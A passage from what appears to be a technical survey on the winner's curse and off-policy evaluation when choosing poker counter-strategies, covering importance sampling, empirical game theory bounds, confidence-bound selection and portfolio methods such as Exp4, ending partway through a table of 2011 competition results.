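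The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep the estimates stable. The penalty splits *b* about equally, so the fitted model predicts that *x* matters only half as much at A. The best policy under this model sends everyone with a negative *x* to A. If *x* has a standard normal distribution, the predicted gain is *b*/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20*b* per person, but the true gain is zero.

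Bastani and colleagues prove that an independent second sample need not help. As the sample grows, the model's error on data like the historical data goes to zero and models fitted to separate samples agree more and more closely, but the gain forecast by the second model stays too high by at least about 0.13*b*. The proof assumes that the share of people sent to A shrinks as the sample grows. With a fixed share, the bias would eventually fade, so the theorem shows a problem with rarely observed options rather than with large samples in general.

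Poker has many rarely observed options. If an information set appears in neither half of a record, two models that use the always-call default there will predict the same profit from leading play into it. Shrinking both models towards the same wrong prior has a similar effect where there are few observations.

#### The refugee simulation

Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations to see how large the effect could be in practice. Two published studies had estimated that better matching would raise employment by 22–75%. In the simulation, each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Some locations were better than others, but each location helped every refugee equally. Since every location was also filled, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate.

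They fitted models to 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and repeated the assignment and evaluation 250 times. With boosted trees, the kind of model used in one of the published studies, estimating the gain with the same model that chose the assignments gave a false gain of around 60%. Penalized logistic regression and a type of random forest gave smaller false gains.

They then evaluated the assignments with 250 new models, each fitted to a bootstrap sample (a random resample of the original data, drawn with replacement). The false gain did not shrink for the logistic regression, shrank but remained large for the boosted trees, and mostly disappeared for the random forests. In other versions of the simulation, the random forests again had sizeable errors. A reweighting estimate that used only observed outcomes was right on average, but too noisy to be conclusive.

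Bootstrap samples overlap with the original data, so this experiment does not test an independent second model. The evidence against using one comes from the theory. The simulations also do not show that the published matching policies fail. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both teams, one team produced new estimates of its gains that did not rely on a model of the missing outcomes.

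Splitting the data removes the selection bias when the estimates are unbiased, as when a player chooses from a short list and measures each option directly. With fitted models, fully separating selection from evaluation takes four samples: two to fit the models, one to optimize the policy and one to evaluate it. A poker player would need only the two for fitting models, since the rules give the probability of every deal.

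### Payoff tables from simulation

If all the strategies are computer programs, a researcher can play each pair many times and record the average payoffs in a table. Each entry is an unbiased estimate from real games, with no opponent model involved. But the highest entry in a column is still too high on average, because choosing the highest favors entries that sampling error has raised.

One protection is to bound all the errors at once. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, so is the one that the search picks, and the chosen strategy earns at most 2ε less than the best one. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove the corresponding result for equilibria. In an equilibrium of the estimated table, no player seems to gain by switching strategy. The estimate may be up to ε too low for the alternative and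 up to ε too high for the current strategy, so the real gain from switching is at most 2ε.

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the number of games needed for each combination of strategies. If payoffs span a range *c* and the table has *m* payoffs, then

*n* = *c*² ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

games are enough for all the errors to be below ε with probability 1 − δ. The number of payoffs appears inside a logarithm, so large tables cost little extra. The precision is what costs so much.

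Tuyls and colleagues illustrate this with Leduc hold'em. Their table had three strategies for each player and 100 games per pair, and payoffs could range from −13 to 13 chips. They would have needed 886,000 games per pair to guarantee errors below 0.05 chips with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 100 games guarantee only errors below about 4.7 chips, and the table's entries ranged from −6.1 to 1.06.

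#### Bootstrapped regret

Such bounds allow for the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Wellman and colleagues describe a way to estimate them from the data. The regret of a pair of strategies is the most that either player could gain by switching. A researcher first finds an equilibrium of the estimated table, then

1. draws a new sample for every entry, with replacement, from the payoffs already recorded for it;
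2. computes a new table from these samples;
3. calculates the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table;
4. repeats this many times.

The resampled tables differ from the estimated table about as much as the estimated table should differ from the true one, so the regrets show how badly the equilibrium might do in the real game.

One example is a small auction game with two strategies and 20 samples per cell. A general bound gave an ε of 5.63, which is too large to be useful. Over 50 resampled tables, the regret had a mean of 0.24, a median of 0.16, and a 95% level of 0.72. The game was simple enough to solve exactly, and the true regret was 0.01.

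The equilibrium did better than the bootstrap suggested, but one example is not enough to tell whether the method is too cautious. Wellman and colleagues report that bootstrapped regret was often well calibrated in earlier tests. It may still be too high, because regret is the largest of several possible gains, and noise in the payoffs tends to inflate it. This makes an equilibrium look less stable than it is, through the same effect that makes a chosen strategy look too good.

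#### Errors that matter and errors that do not

The 2ε bound depends on the worst entry in the table, even if nobody would ever play the strategies concerned. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, replace it with one that weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy leads to it. If that strategy plays column *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, a player's regret is at most

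2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ *q*ⱼ |errorᵢⱼ|.

For example, if the opponent plays three columns with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the errors in those columns are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.50, the old bound is 1.00 and the new one is 0.022. An even tighter version counts only errors that undervalue a rejected strategy or overvalue a chosen one, because only those can do harm.

In 240 runs on synthetic games, all the bounds held, and the tightest averaged a quarter of the old bound. It typically overstated the true regret by a factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the old bound. These calculations require the true payoffs, so a researcher can use them to study a method but not to check a table whose true payoffs are unknown. The comparison did not include the two cyber-defence simulators that motivated the work.

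For practical use, Lanier and colleagues offer a bound that sets every unsimulated payoff to the highest possible value when judging whether a player would want to switch. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, it remains valid when the researcher looks at early results before deciding which entries to simulate next. But it needs a lot of data. In their synthetic games, each run had noise of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and they used four runs per entry. The allowance for noise alone is then 0.48, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 runs per entry.

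### Comparing scores from different tests

Programs that learn to exploit many opponents also need to be tested on held-out opponents, which they did not meet in training. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker program against a set of hand-made weak players and tested it on others. In Leduc hold'em, the program won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the training opponents, twice as much as a program trained only against versions of itself, and its results against the new opponents followed a similar trend. In Kuhn poker, its average winnings from the new opponents hardly rose during training, although it captured a growing share of what each could lose. The two measures differed because opponents with little to lose barely affect an average measured in chips.

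Caen and colleagues also tested StratFormer, their neural-network program for Leduc, against 12 opponents it had not met in training. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy playing the same deals. The margin was 0.821 against one very aggressive opponent and averaged only 0.041 against the other 11. The test opponents came from the same procedure as the training opponents, with different random seeds, so the test gives little evidence of how StratFormer would do against players with other kinds of weakness.

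To find out which parts of the design mattered, Caen and colleagues trained variants that each lacked one part. They scored the full program in three trials of 3,000 hands per opponent after training, but took the variants' scores from single trials of 1,500 hands during training. They state that relative comparisons remain valid, but this is doubtful for small differences.

The main variant skipped the phase in which the program learns to predict its opponent before trying to exploit it. Its average gain is 0.102 in the paper's table and 0.111 in the text, compared with 0.106 for the full program. The reported intervals imply a standard error of roughly 0.007 for the full program's average. Each variant played a sixth as many hands, so its standard error would be about 0.018, and neither figure for the main variant is distinguishable from 0.106.

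Playing more hands would reduce the noise but would not make the two kinds of score comparable. Researchers often use training-time scores to decide when to stop or which version to keep, which makes the best score too high. Caen and colleagues do not report choosing versions this way, so the direction of any bias is unknown. The largest differences are probably real, such as the drop to −0.004 when they changed how the program was penalized for leaving equilibrium. To establish whether the separate learning phase increases winnings, the full program and the variant would have to play the same opponents, with the same deals, after training has ended.

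## Estimating payoffs from games played with a different strategy

Often the only evidence about a new counter-strategy is a record of games in which the player used a different strategy. A second opponent model fitted to those games may repeat the first one's errors. Importance sampling needs no opponent model. It averages the results of the recorded hands, giving more weight to hands that the new strategy would have produced more often than the old one did. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) adapted the method to games with hidden information and tested it in limit hold'em.

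### Reweighting recorded hands

Call the strategy in the record *d* and the strategy we want to evaluate *a*. The probability of a complete hand *z* is a product with one factor for each deal and each action. Let P_d(*z*) be the product of the factors for our own actions when we play *d*, and P_a(*z*) the same product when we play *a*. The remaining factors, for the cards and the opponent's actions, multiply to Q(*z*). The weight of a hand is its probability under *a* divided by its probability under *d*:

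*w*(*z*) = P_a(*z*) Q(*z*) / (P_d(*z*) Q(*z*)) = P_a(*z*) / P_d(*z*).

Q(*z*) cancels, so we can compute the weight from our own two strategies. The estimate is the average of weight times payoff over the record. If u(*z*) is the payoff of a hand, the expected value of this estimate is

Σ P_d(*z*) Q(*z*) × *w*(*z*) × u(*z*) = Σ P_a(*z*) Q(*z*) u(*z*) = u(*a*, σ),

where the sums run over all possible hands. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any strategy that we fix before looking at the record.

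Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the jack, and *d* bluffs with it 20% of the time. We want to know what a strategy that bluffs 50% of the time would earn. Each bluff gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each check gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

| Hand | Number | Total payoff | Weight | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 80 | −80 | 0.625 | −50 |
| Bluff, opponent folds | 6 | +6 | 2.5 | +15 |
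| Bluff, opponent calls | 14 | −28 | 2.5 | −70 |
| All | 100 | −102 | | −105 |

The recorded strategy lost 1.02 chips a hand, and we estimate that the new one would lose 1.05. The estimate is exactly right here because the counts match the average for an opponent who always calls with the king and calls with the queen 40% of the time. We calculated it without using the calling rates or the opponent's cards.

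Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 64 for this record of 100 hands. For a strategy that always bluffs, the checks get a weight of 0 and the bluffs a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 20. Weights also multiply across the decisions within a hand. If each hand contained eight decisions like this one, with the old strategy taking an action 20% of the time and the new strategy taking it half the time, the effective sample size would be about one thirty-sixth of the number of hands.

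### What the record has to contain

The recorded strategy must sometimes play every sequence of actions that the new strategy might play, a condition called coverage. If *d* never bluffs with the jack, the record consists of 100 checks, each with a weight of 0.5. The estimate for the strategy that bluffs half the time is then −0.5 instead of −1.05, because the missing hands count as zero payoffs. The estimate is too high when the unrecorded hands would lose money and too low when they would win.

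A better calculation cannot fill such a gap. In *Rank Without an Oracle*, Wang, Cao and Tang (2026) construct two three-player games that differ only in what one player earns from an action that the player never takes in the record. Switching to that action is worth 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other. Both games produce any given record with the same probability, so any rule for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Their method, which chooses between payoff models for recorded play, gives no answer if the record lacks coverage or the estimates are too imprecise. In their simulations, it answered far less often when coverage was weak.

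A player who is still collecting data can improve coverage by choosing what to play. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes how playing mostly high-payoff actions leaves too little evidence about other actions that a later strategy may need. For example, poker players who want to test bluffs have to make some, including ones they expect to lose money.

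The opponent must also use the same probabilities against *a* as against *d*, or Q(*z*) would not cancel. An opponent who calls more often after seeing many bluffs violates this, because the new strategy's extra bluffs would lead to more calls than there were in the recorded games.

The player also has to know the probabilities with which the recorded strategy chose its actions. A program can look them up, but a person would have to estimate how often they bluffed. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured the effect of using estimated probabilities in a different setting, rules for giving a treatment to a limited share of a population. Replacing the exact probabilities with estimates did more harm than anything else in the benchmark, raising the share of test cases in which importance sampling failed from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%.

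Li also tested the effective sample size as a warning sign of unreliable estimates. It was good at showing which records would produce them, but weak at comparing candidates within a single record, which a player must do to choose a counter-strategy.

### Imagined cards and imagined folds

Bowling and colleagues reduce the noise by also scoring hands that did not happen but whose outcome the record reveals.

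One kind has the same betting but different private cards. As with AIVAT, this works because the opponent cannot see our cards. In Kuhn poker, suppose the recorded strategy always bets with the king and bets 20% of the time with the jack, while the new one bets 50% of the time with the jack and always with the king. We bet, and the opponent calls with the queen. With the king we win two chips, and with the jack we lose two. The estimator scores both possibilities, whichever card we held:

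(1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2)) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83.

The numerator contains the new strategy's probability of betting with each card, and the denominator is the sum of the recorded strategy's probabilities. This removes the luck of having held one card rather than the other. It also prevents very large weights, because the denominator is small only if the recorded strategy seldom bets this way with any card. Basic importance sampling would give a bet with the jack a weight of 2.5, but here the weight is 0.5/1.2, or 0.42.

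Coverage improves as well. If the recorded strategy had never bluffed with the jack, its bets with the king would still show how a queen responds to a bet, but not how a king responds, since the opponent cannot also hold the king. Such gaps are much rarer in hold'em, where we could hold any of 990 pairs once the opponent's cards and all five public cards are known.

The other kind of imagined hand ends in an earlier fold. A player who folds loses what they have already put in the pot, so we know the result without knowing how the opponent would have continued. When both players' cards are known, we also know the result of a call that ends the last round of betting. Suppose we check the queen, the opponent bets with the king, and the new strategy checks as often as the old one but then folds 60% of the time. The estimator scores the hand as 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.4 whether we actually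 called or folded, so our random choice between the two no longer adds noise.

The estimators remain unbiased when coverage holds and the record includes all the cards. They can also be combined with corrections for luck in the cards, such as AIVAT's. Burch and colleagues note that the imagined hands do not reduce the noise from the player's random choices between actions that do not end the hand.

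### One million hands against PsOpti4

Bowling and colleagues recorded a million hands of S2298 against PsOpti4, with both players' cards visible. They used this record to estimate how much two other programs, Orange and the near-equilibrium CFR8, would win against PsOpti4. The error in the table is for a record of 1,000 hands and includes both bias and noise. All figures are in mb/h.

| Estimator | CFR8, standard deviation per hand | CFR8, error | Orange, standard deviation per hand | Orange, error |
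|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic importance sampling | 62,543 | 1,988 | 20,559 | 669 |
| Imagined folds | 61,481 | 1,948 | 17,923 | 572 |
| Imagined cards | 8,518 | 270 | 8,591 | 272 |
| Imagined cards, luck correction | 3,254 | 109 | 3,154 | 100 |
| Imagined cards and folds, luck correction | 2,514 | 80 | 2,421 | 77 |

Basic importance sampling is useless here because its error for CFR8 is more than twice what a player loses by always folding. The imagined cards help most. Imagined folds hardly help alone but remove a good part of the noise left after the other corrections. With all the corrections combined, the variance for CFR8 falls by a factor of about 600, so 1,000 hands give as precise an estimate as about 600,000 did without them.

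The final error of 80 mb/h is even smaller than the 161 to 170 mb/h error from having a program play 1,000 hands itself and counting its winnings. It is still more than the 50 mb/h that a strong player can hope to win. Over the full million hands, the noise would fall to about 2.5 mb/h.

S2298 never plays some sequences, so coverage was incomplete. Basic importance sampling had a measured bias of 200 ± 122 mb/h for CFR8 and 159 ± 40 mb/h for Orange. With all three improvements, the measured biases were 2 and 6 mb/h, too small to distinguish from zero. The imagined cards probably filled most of the gaps, since using them required S2298 to bet in a given way with only some of its possible hands.

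#### When folded cards stay hidden

After a fold, the record of a card game usually doesn't show the opponent's cards. In that case, Bowling and colleagues score every imagined hand that is consistent with what the player saw and leave the weights unchanged, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The luck correction needs both players' cards, so they use the corrected result when the cards are known and the raw winnings otherwise.

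| Program evaluated | Imagined cards, bias | Imagined cards, error | With luck correction, bias | With luck correction, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2298 | 5 | 133 | 96 | 127 |
| CFR8 | 13 | 250 | 101 | 162 |
| Orange | 3 | 256 | 203 | 237 |

The biases with imagined cards alone are within the margin of error. Adding the luck correction reduces the total error over 1,000 hands but introduces a bias of 100 to 200 mb/h. One reason is that the correction is applied only to hands where the cards are known, which excludes hands with a fold. Because the two kinds of hands differ, the corrections no longer average out to zero.

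### Whether bias matters for choosing

Bowling and colleagues consider bias acceptable for a player who uses past games to pick a strategy, if it comes with much less noise, because the goal is an estimate with as little error as possible. This is right for a single estimate, but when the player is choosing between strategies, bias matters only if it differs between them.

With the luck correction, S2298 and CFR8 have almost the same bias, 96 and 101 mb/h, so a comparison between them is off by only 5 mb/h if both estimates are too high. Orange's bias is about 100 mb/h larger than CFR8's, and that difference is twice a strong player's winnings. The published biases are all positive but may be absolute values. If two of them have opposite signs, the error in comparing those programs is even larger.

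Suppose that either CFR8 or Orange truly wins 50 mb/h more than the other, that both estimates are biased upward, and that the errors are normal and independent. The table gives the chance of choosing the better program.

| Hands in the record | Imagined cards only | With luck correction, CFR8 better | With luck correction, Orange better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 38% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 18% | over 99% |
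| 100,000 | 92% | under 1% | over 99% |

If either program is equally likely to be the better one, the biased estimator is right slightly more often with 1,000 hands, 59% of the time against 56%, so the remark holds for short records. With 10,000 hands, the unbiased estimator is right more often, and with 100,000 the biased one chooses Orange almost regardless of which program is better. Because both estimates come from the same hands, their errors are probably positively correlated, which would let the unbiased estimator overtake the biased one with even fewer hands.

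A bias that is the same for every candidate can still mislead a player deciding whether to play at all, because each candidate looks 100 mb/h better than it is.

### The highest of several unbiased estimates

Importance sampling removes the opponent model but not the selection bias. Suppose three candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 80 mb/h, the lowest reported for CFR8 over 1,000 hands. The highest estimate is then about 0.846 × 80 = 68 mb/h too high on average, although each estimate is unbiased. This bias is calculated rather than measured, because Bowling and colleagues report the errors of individual estimates and do not select a winner. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 because the estimates used the same hands, the bias would be 48 mb/h. With a million hands and independent errors, it would be about 2 mb/h.

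Importance sampling estimates can also be much noisier for some strategies than for others. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, point out that a bad strategy can win the comparison just because its estimate varies so much. With basic importance sampling and 1,000 hands, the noise was about 1,980 mb/h for CFR8 and 161 mb/h for S2298, the strategy that had played the hands. If CFR8 were truly 50 mb/h worse and the errors were normal, a player would still choose it 49% of the time. In those cases, its estimate would be about 1,600 mb/h too high on average.

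A search over all possible strategies can inflate the estimate more, because it can exclude recorded games by giving them zero weight. Take the earlier game in which both players see a coloured light before they throw. Suppose the opponent throws at random and we have thrown at random in 1,000 games, each with a different colour. We use only the recorded payoffs. For each colour where we won, the search repeats our throw, which gets a weight of 3. For every other colour, it picks a throw that we did not make, so the game gets a weight of 0. We won about a third of the games, so the estimate is ⅓ × 3 × 1 = +1, the payoff for winning every game, while the true payoff is 0. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) calls this propensity overfitting.

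### A separate record

Held-out games correct the selected estimate here too, but make it less precise. In the example with three equal candidates, choosing and estimating on all 1,000 hands gives a forecast with an upward bias of 68 mb/h and a total error of about 90. Choosing on one half of the hands and estimating on the other removes the bias, but the forecast then comes from only 500 hands and has an error of 113, so it is usually further from the truth.

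Doubly robust estimation can recover some of the lost precision by using the opponent model. The model predicts the payoff of the new strategy, and importance sampling corrects the prediction by reweighting the model's errors on the recorded games. A poor model adds noise, but Bastani and colleagues note that the estimate stays unbiased however wrong the model is, provided that the player fits it on separate data and knows the probabilities with which the recorded strategy chose its actions.

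Fitting only this auxiliary model on separate data does not remove the optimism. Li examined the bias that arises when the same data are used to choose a treatment rule and to evaluate it, and compared two ways of splitting the data. Fitting only the model on separate data made the optimism slightly worse. Choosing the rule itself on separate data reduced the size of the bias by 58–92% across eight simulated settings, but, like cross-validation, this estimates the value of rules chosen from only part of the data.

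Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with medium-sized data sets, like their simulated one of about 30,000 refugees. A model fitted to that many cases looks accurate and predicts a stable gain, but the importance-sampling estimate is still too noisy to show whether that prediction is wrong. The same could happen in poker. If an opponent model predicts winnings of 50 mb/h and the true value is 0, an unbiased estimate with an error of 80 mb/h will seldom reveal the mistake.

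### Shrinkage and clipped weights

Bayesian shrinkage works on these estimates as it does on predictions from a model. If true payoffs vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 30 mb/h and the estimates have a standard error of 80 mb/h, the formula for normal errors keeps 12% of the difference between an estimate and the prior mean. For a standard error of 1,980 mb/h, it keeps almost none of the difference, so a very noisy candidate can no longer be chosen because of a lucky estimate. As before, the accuracy of the forecast depends on the prior.

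Another remedy is to clip the weights by replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses a variant that raises recorded probabilities below 1/*n*^¼ to that value, where *n* is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the minimum probability is 0.1, so no weight can exceed 10. Clipping reduces noise but pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly for strategies that differ a lot from the recorded one. If all payoffs are positive, those strategies look worse than they are, which biases the choice towards the recorded strategy.

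Poker payoffs can also be negative, and clipping may then make a bad strategy look better than it is. In the Kuhn example, a limit of 2 changes the estimate for always bluffing with the jack from −1.1 to −0.44. Always checking has a weight of only 1.25, below the limit, so its estimate stays at the correct value of −1, and bluffing now ranks above checking instead of below it.

*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one. For positive payoffs, a weighted payoff *x* becomes ln(1 + λ*x*)/λ. With λ at 0.1, 1 becomes 0.95, 10 becomes 6.9, and 100 becomes 24. Ryu and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, called freezing, which counts a weighted payoff above the limit as zero. Freezing improved the strategies learned from small samples.

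These methods rely on all payoffs having the same sign. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) explains that when payoffs are positive, a few huge weights can make an estimate far too high, but the estimate is very unlikely to be far too low. When payoffs can have either sign, a huge weight can fall on a win or a loss, so the estimate can be far too high or far too low.

A poker player could make all results positive by adding 24 small bets, the most anyone can lose in a hand of limit hold'em. But the weights then multiply these extra bets too, so if clipping removes 1% of a strategy's total weight, its estimate drops by about 240 mb/h, far more than the differences the player wants to detect.

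### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

A player can instead subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and choose the strategy with the highest result. Suppose one candidate has an estimate of 100 mb/h with a standard error of 80, and another has an estimate of 40 mb/h with a standard error of 10. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives one-sided 95% lower confidence bounds of −31 and +24 mb/h, so the player chooses the second.

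The argument for this rule is short. Let L(*x*) be the lower bound for strategy *x*, *k* the strategy with the highest bound, and *b* the truly best candidate. Suppose all the bounds hold, and L(*b*) is at most *m* below the true payoff of *b*. Then

u(*k*, σ) ≥ L(*k*) ≥ L(*b*) ≥ u(*b*, σ) − *m*.

The player loses at most *m* by choosing *k*, and *m* depends only on how well the record covers the best strategy. A badly covered candidate may have an estimate that is far too high, but it also has a large margin. As *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes, a player who chooses by the estimates alone needs a record that covers every candidate well.

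Sakhi and colleagues tested the rule on 11 classification data sets converted into decision problems, with ten random seeds each. The four candidates were the deliberately poor recorded strategy, a nearly ideal one, and two learned from the data. In these 110 cases, methods based on confidence bounds never chose a candidate worse than the recorded strategy, but methods using uncorrected estimates sometimes did. The logarithmic version also found the best candidate about as often as the better of the two uncorrected methods.

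Ryu and colleagues derived a bound that adapts to the variance of the weighted payoffs and used it to choose among 48 learned strategies. Like the previous experiment, theirs did not involve a game. The bound did best, or about as well as the best method, in all nine combinations of data set and sample size. But the other methods also used pessimistic estimates, so the experiment does not show whether pessimistic estimates lead to better choices than estimates with no pessimism.

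The lower-bound rule may miss the best counter-strategy if that strategy is unlike anything in the record. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the rule succeeds partly because the best option is also the one that appears most often in the data. By contrast, if a poker player has mostly played an equilibrium strategy, the most profitable counter-strategy may bluff far more often than the player did. Its estimated payoff will then have a wide margin of error, and the rule will penalize it until the record contains more bluffs.

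The rule also doesn't correct an inflated forecast. If all candidates have the same standard error, it subtracts the same margin from each and picks the same winner as before, with the same 68 mb/h of selection bias. The lower bound is safe to quote only if the margin allows for the number of candidates. With three candidates and standard errors of 80 mb/h, a joint 95% guarantee requires a margin of about 170 mb/h. If all three strategies truly win 50 mb/h, the highest estimate would average about 118 mb/h, and the player could guarantee only −52 mb/h.

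*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses a less conservative method. It uses the data to find which candidates could plausibly be the best, then sets the margin for those alone. The confidence interval for the selected strategy remains valid when several candidates are equally good.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, also take the later test into account when choosing the strategy. The estimated gain over the recorded strategy is the average of (*w* − 1) times the payoff, so hands with a weight of 1 add no noise. A poker player who changes only how often they bluff with certain cards leaves most weights at 1 and can confirm a small gain with fewer hands. The strategy whose gain is easiest to confirm therefore stays close to the recorded one. Beyond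 that point, any further increase in expected winnings makes the gain harder to confirm.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, 2026) applies similar caution to finding equilibria from a fixed record of play. Such a record usually covers too little of a game to verify that any proposed solution is an equilibrium. The method favours solutions that are likely to leave players little to gain by switching strategies in the real game, and it found better solutions than earlier methods did.

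## Choosing among counter-strategies during live play

In live play, every game gives the player new evidence about the chosen counter-strategy. If its predicted payoff was too high, the player can find that out and switch, but still bears any losses from using it in the meantime.

Suppose two counter-strategies each truly win half their games, and the player tries each once. There is a 75% chance that at least one wins, so the higher of the two observed win rates averages 75%. If the player then plays a third game with whichever strategy did better, tossing a coin after a tie, the higher observed win rate averages 69%. If the player instead picks the strategy for the third game at random, the average stays at 75%. Playing the leader reduces the overestimate because the leader's record is more likely to be inflated.

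Each strategy's win rate averages 44% after the third game, below the true 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a strategy that starts with a lucky win gets more games, which pull its average back down, while one that starts with an unlucky loss gets no more games, so its average stays too low.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate this effect from selection bias. For a strategy named in advance,

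bias of its average = −Cov(average, number of games) / E[number of games].

If good results lead a player to use a strategy for more games, the covariance between the number of games and the average payoff is positive, and the average is biased downward. Picking the strategy with the highest average biases the estimate upward, as does stopping after a good result. For example, a player with a true win rate of 25% who stops at the first win will record a win rate of 46% on average. If a player does all of these things, the total bias can be in either direction.

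Detecting an overestimate from winnings alone takes a long time in limit hold'em. Suppose a strategy has a predicted payoff of +50 millibets per hand (mb/h) but actually loses 50 mb/h. With a standard deviation of 6,000 millibets per hand, the player needs 14,400 hands before the gap of 100 mb/h equals two standard errors, while a match in the Annual Computer Poker Competition lasts 3,000 hands. Over 14,400 hands, the strategy loses 720 small bets on average.

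The earlier advice to choose by a lower confidence bound also reverses during live play. A common family of methods, called UCB, chooses the strategy with the highest upper confidence bound. The player wins if that strategy is good, and if it only looked good because of noise, playing it narrows the uncertainty and the player switches to another. When the player chooses from an old record, no new data corrects the mistake, so the same optimism would hurt the player's results.

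### A portfolio of prepared responses

In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013), Bard, Johanson and colleagues prepare a portfolio of counter-strategies before the match. They then use the match only to estimate what each would earn, instead of building an opponent model during play. Their method for limit hold'em has five steps.

1. Take the logs of 13 programs from the 2010 competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each and all cards visible.
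2. Compute a data biased response to each program, which trusts the model only where there are enough observations. Tune each response so that a worst-case opponent in the abstract game could win about 100 mb/h from it.
3. Prune the set. The same calculation also produces a mimic of each program, and the value of a portfolio is what it would win from all the mimics if the player always knew which response to use. Starting from nothing, add whichever response raises this value most, and stop when the increases become small.
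4. During the match, estimate after every hand what each response would have earned, using importance sampling with imagined cards and folds.
5. Give each response a weight that grows with its total estimated winnings, and play the weighted mixture.

The greedy search in the third step finds a portfolio with at least 63% of the value of the best portfolio of the same size. It stopped at four responses.

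The weights in the last step come from an algorithm called Exp4. If G is a response's total estimated winnings so far, its weight is proportional to

exp(η G).

Bard and colleagues set η to 0.025, so a lead of 100 units in G gives a response about 12 times the weight of its rival. They also gave every response a weight of at least 2%, which preserves coverage of the whole portfolio and prevents any basic importance weight from exceeding 50. In *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, Bard (2016) later described the rule as closer to a variant called Exp3G.

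Every hand updates the estimate for every response, including those with little weight. An estimate lowered by bad luck can therefore recover even if the player doesn't choose that response, which removes the cause of the low averages in the two-strategy example. The response with the highest estimate still tends to be overrated.

### The tests against mimics

Bard and colleagues first tested the method in 3,000-hand matches against the mimics. The table gives average winnings in mb/h, with margins of error of about 7, or 13 for UCB against the four opponents. (They count in thousandths of a big blind, which in limit hold'em equals a small bet.)

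| Strategy | Four mimics | All 13 mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 368.7 | 174.3 |
| Best single response of the four | 606.3 | – |
| One response to the pooled data | 682.6 | 275.4 |
| Four responses, UCB | 680.4 | 274.9 |
| Thirteen responses, Exp4 | 660.0 | 290.1 |
| Four responses, Exp4 | 732.5 | 292.9 |

The four responses were built for the four mimics in the first column. The larger portfolio contains the same four responses and nine more, yet it won 72.5 mb/h less against them. Against all 13 mimics, the two portfolios did equally well, even though only the larger one had a response to each.

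UCB did worse than Exp4 with the same four responses. UCB plays one response at a time, and that response may never take some of the actions the others would, so Bard and colleagues did not use the hands it played to estimate the other responses' payoffs.

These tests overstate how well every response built from the 2010 logs performs. A mimic follows the frequencies in the log wherever there are many observations, so it repeats the model's sampling errors. A response's winnings against the mimic are therefore closer to its predicted payoff than to what it would have won against the original program.

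### What the larger portfolio costs

Most of the 72.5 mb/h probably comes from forced exploration. With a minimum weight of 2% per response, the leading response can have up to 94% of the play in a portfolio of four but only 76% in a portfolio of 13, because the nine extra responses take at least 18%.

We can estimate how much that 18% reduces winnings. Given what the small portfolio won, the best response to each of the four mimics must earn about 750 mb/h on average. The four responses averaged 510 mb/h when each was played against all four mimics. If the extra nine also averaged 510, the minimum weights would lose 18% of the 240 mb/h difference, or 43 mb/h. If they did only as well as the equilibrium strategy, the loss would be 69 mb/h.

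That leaves about 4 to 30 mb/h for slower learning and mistaken choices. Selection bias contributes to the mistaken choices. If the responses are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.03 standard deviations too high among four responses and 1.67 among 13. But an inflated estimate lowers winnings only if it leads to choosing a worse response. Bard and colleagues attribute the difference to learning with unnecessary strategies and do not divide it further. Testing a portfolio of 13 responses with a smaller minimum weight would have helped separate the causes.

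### The 2011 competition and later entries

A harder test used the programs from the 2011 competition, which none of the responses had been built for. Bard and colleagues replaced the results of their own 2011 entry (third place, 224 ± 6 mb/h) with those of new matches that each portfolio played on the competition's server.

| Version of the field | Portfolio | Next program |
|---|---|---|
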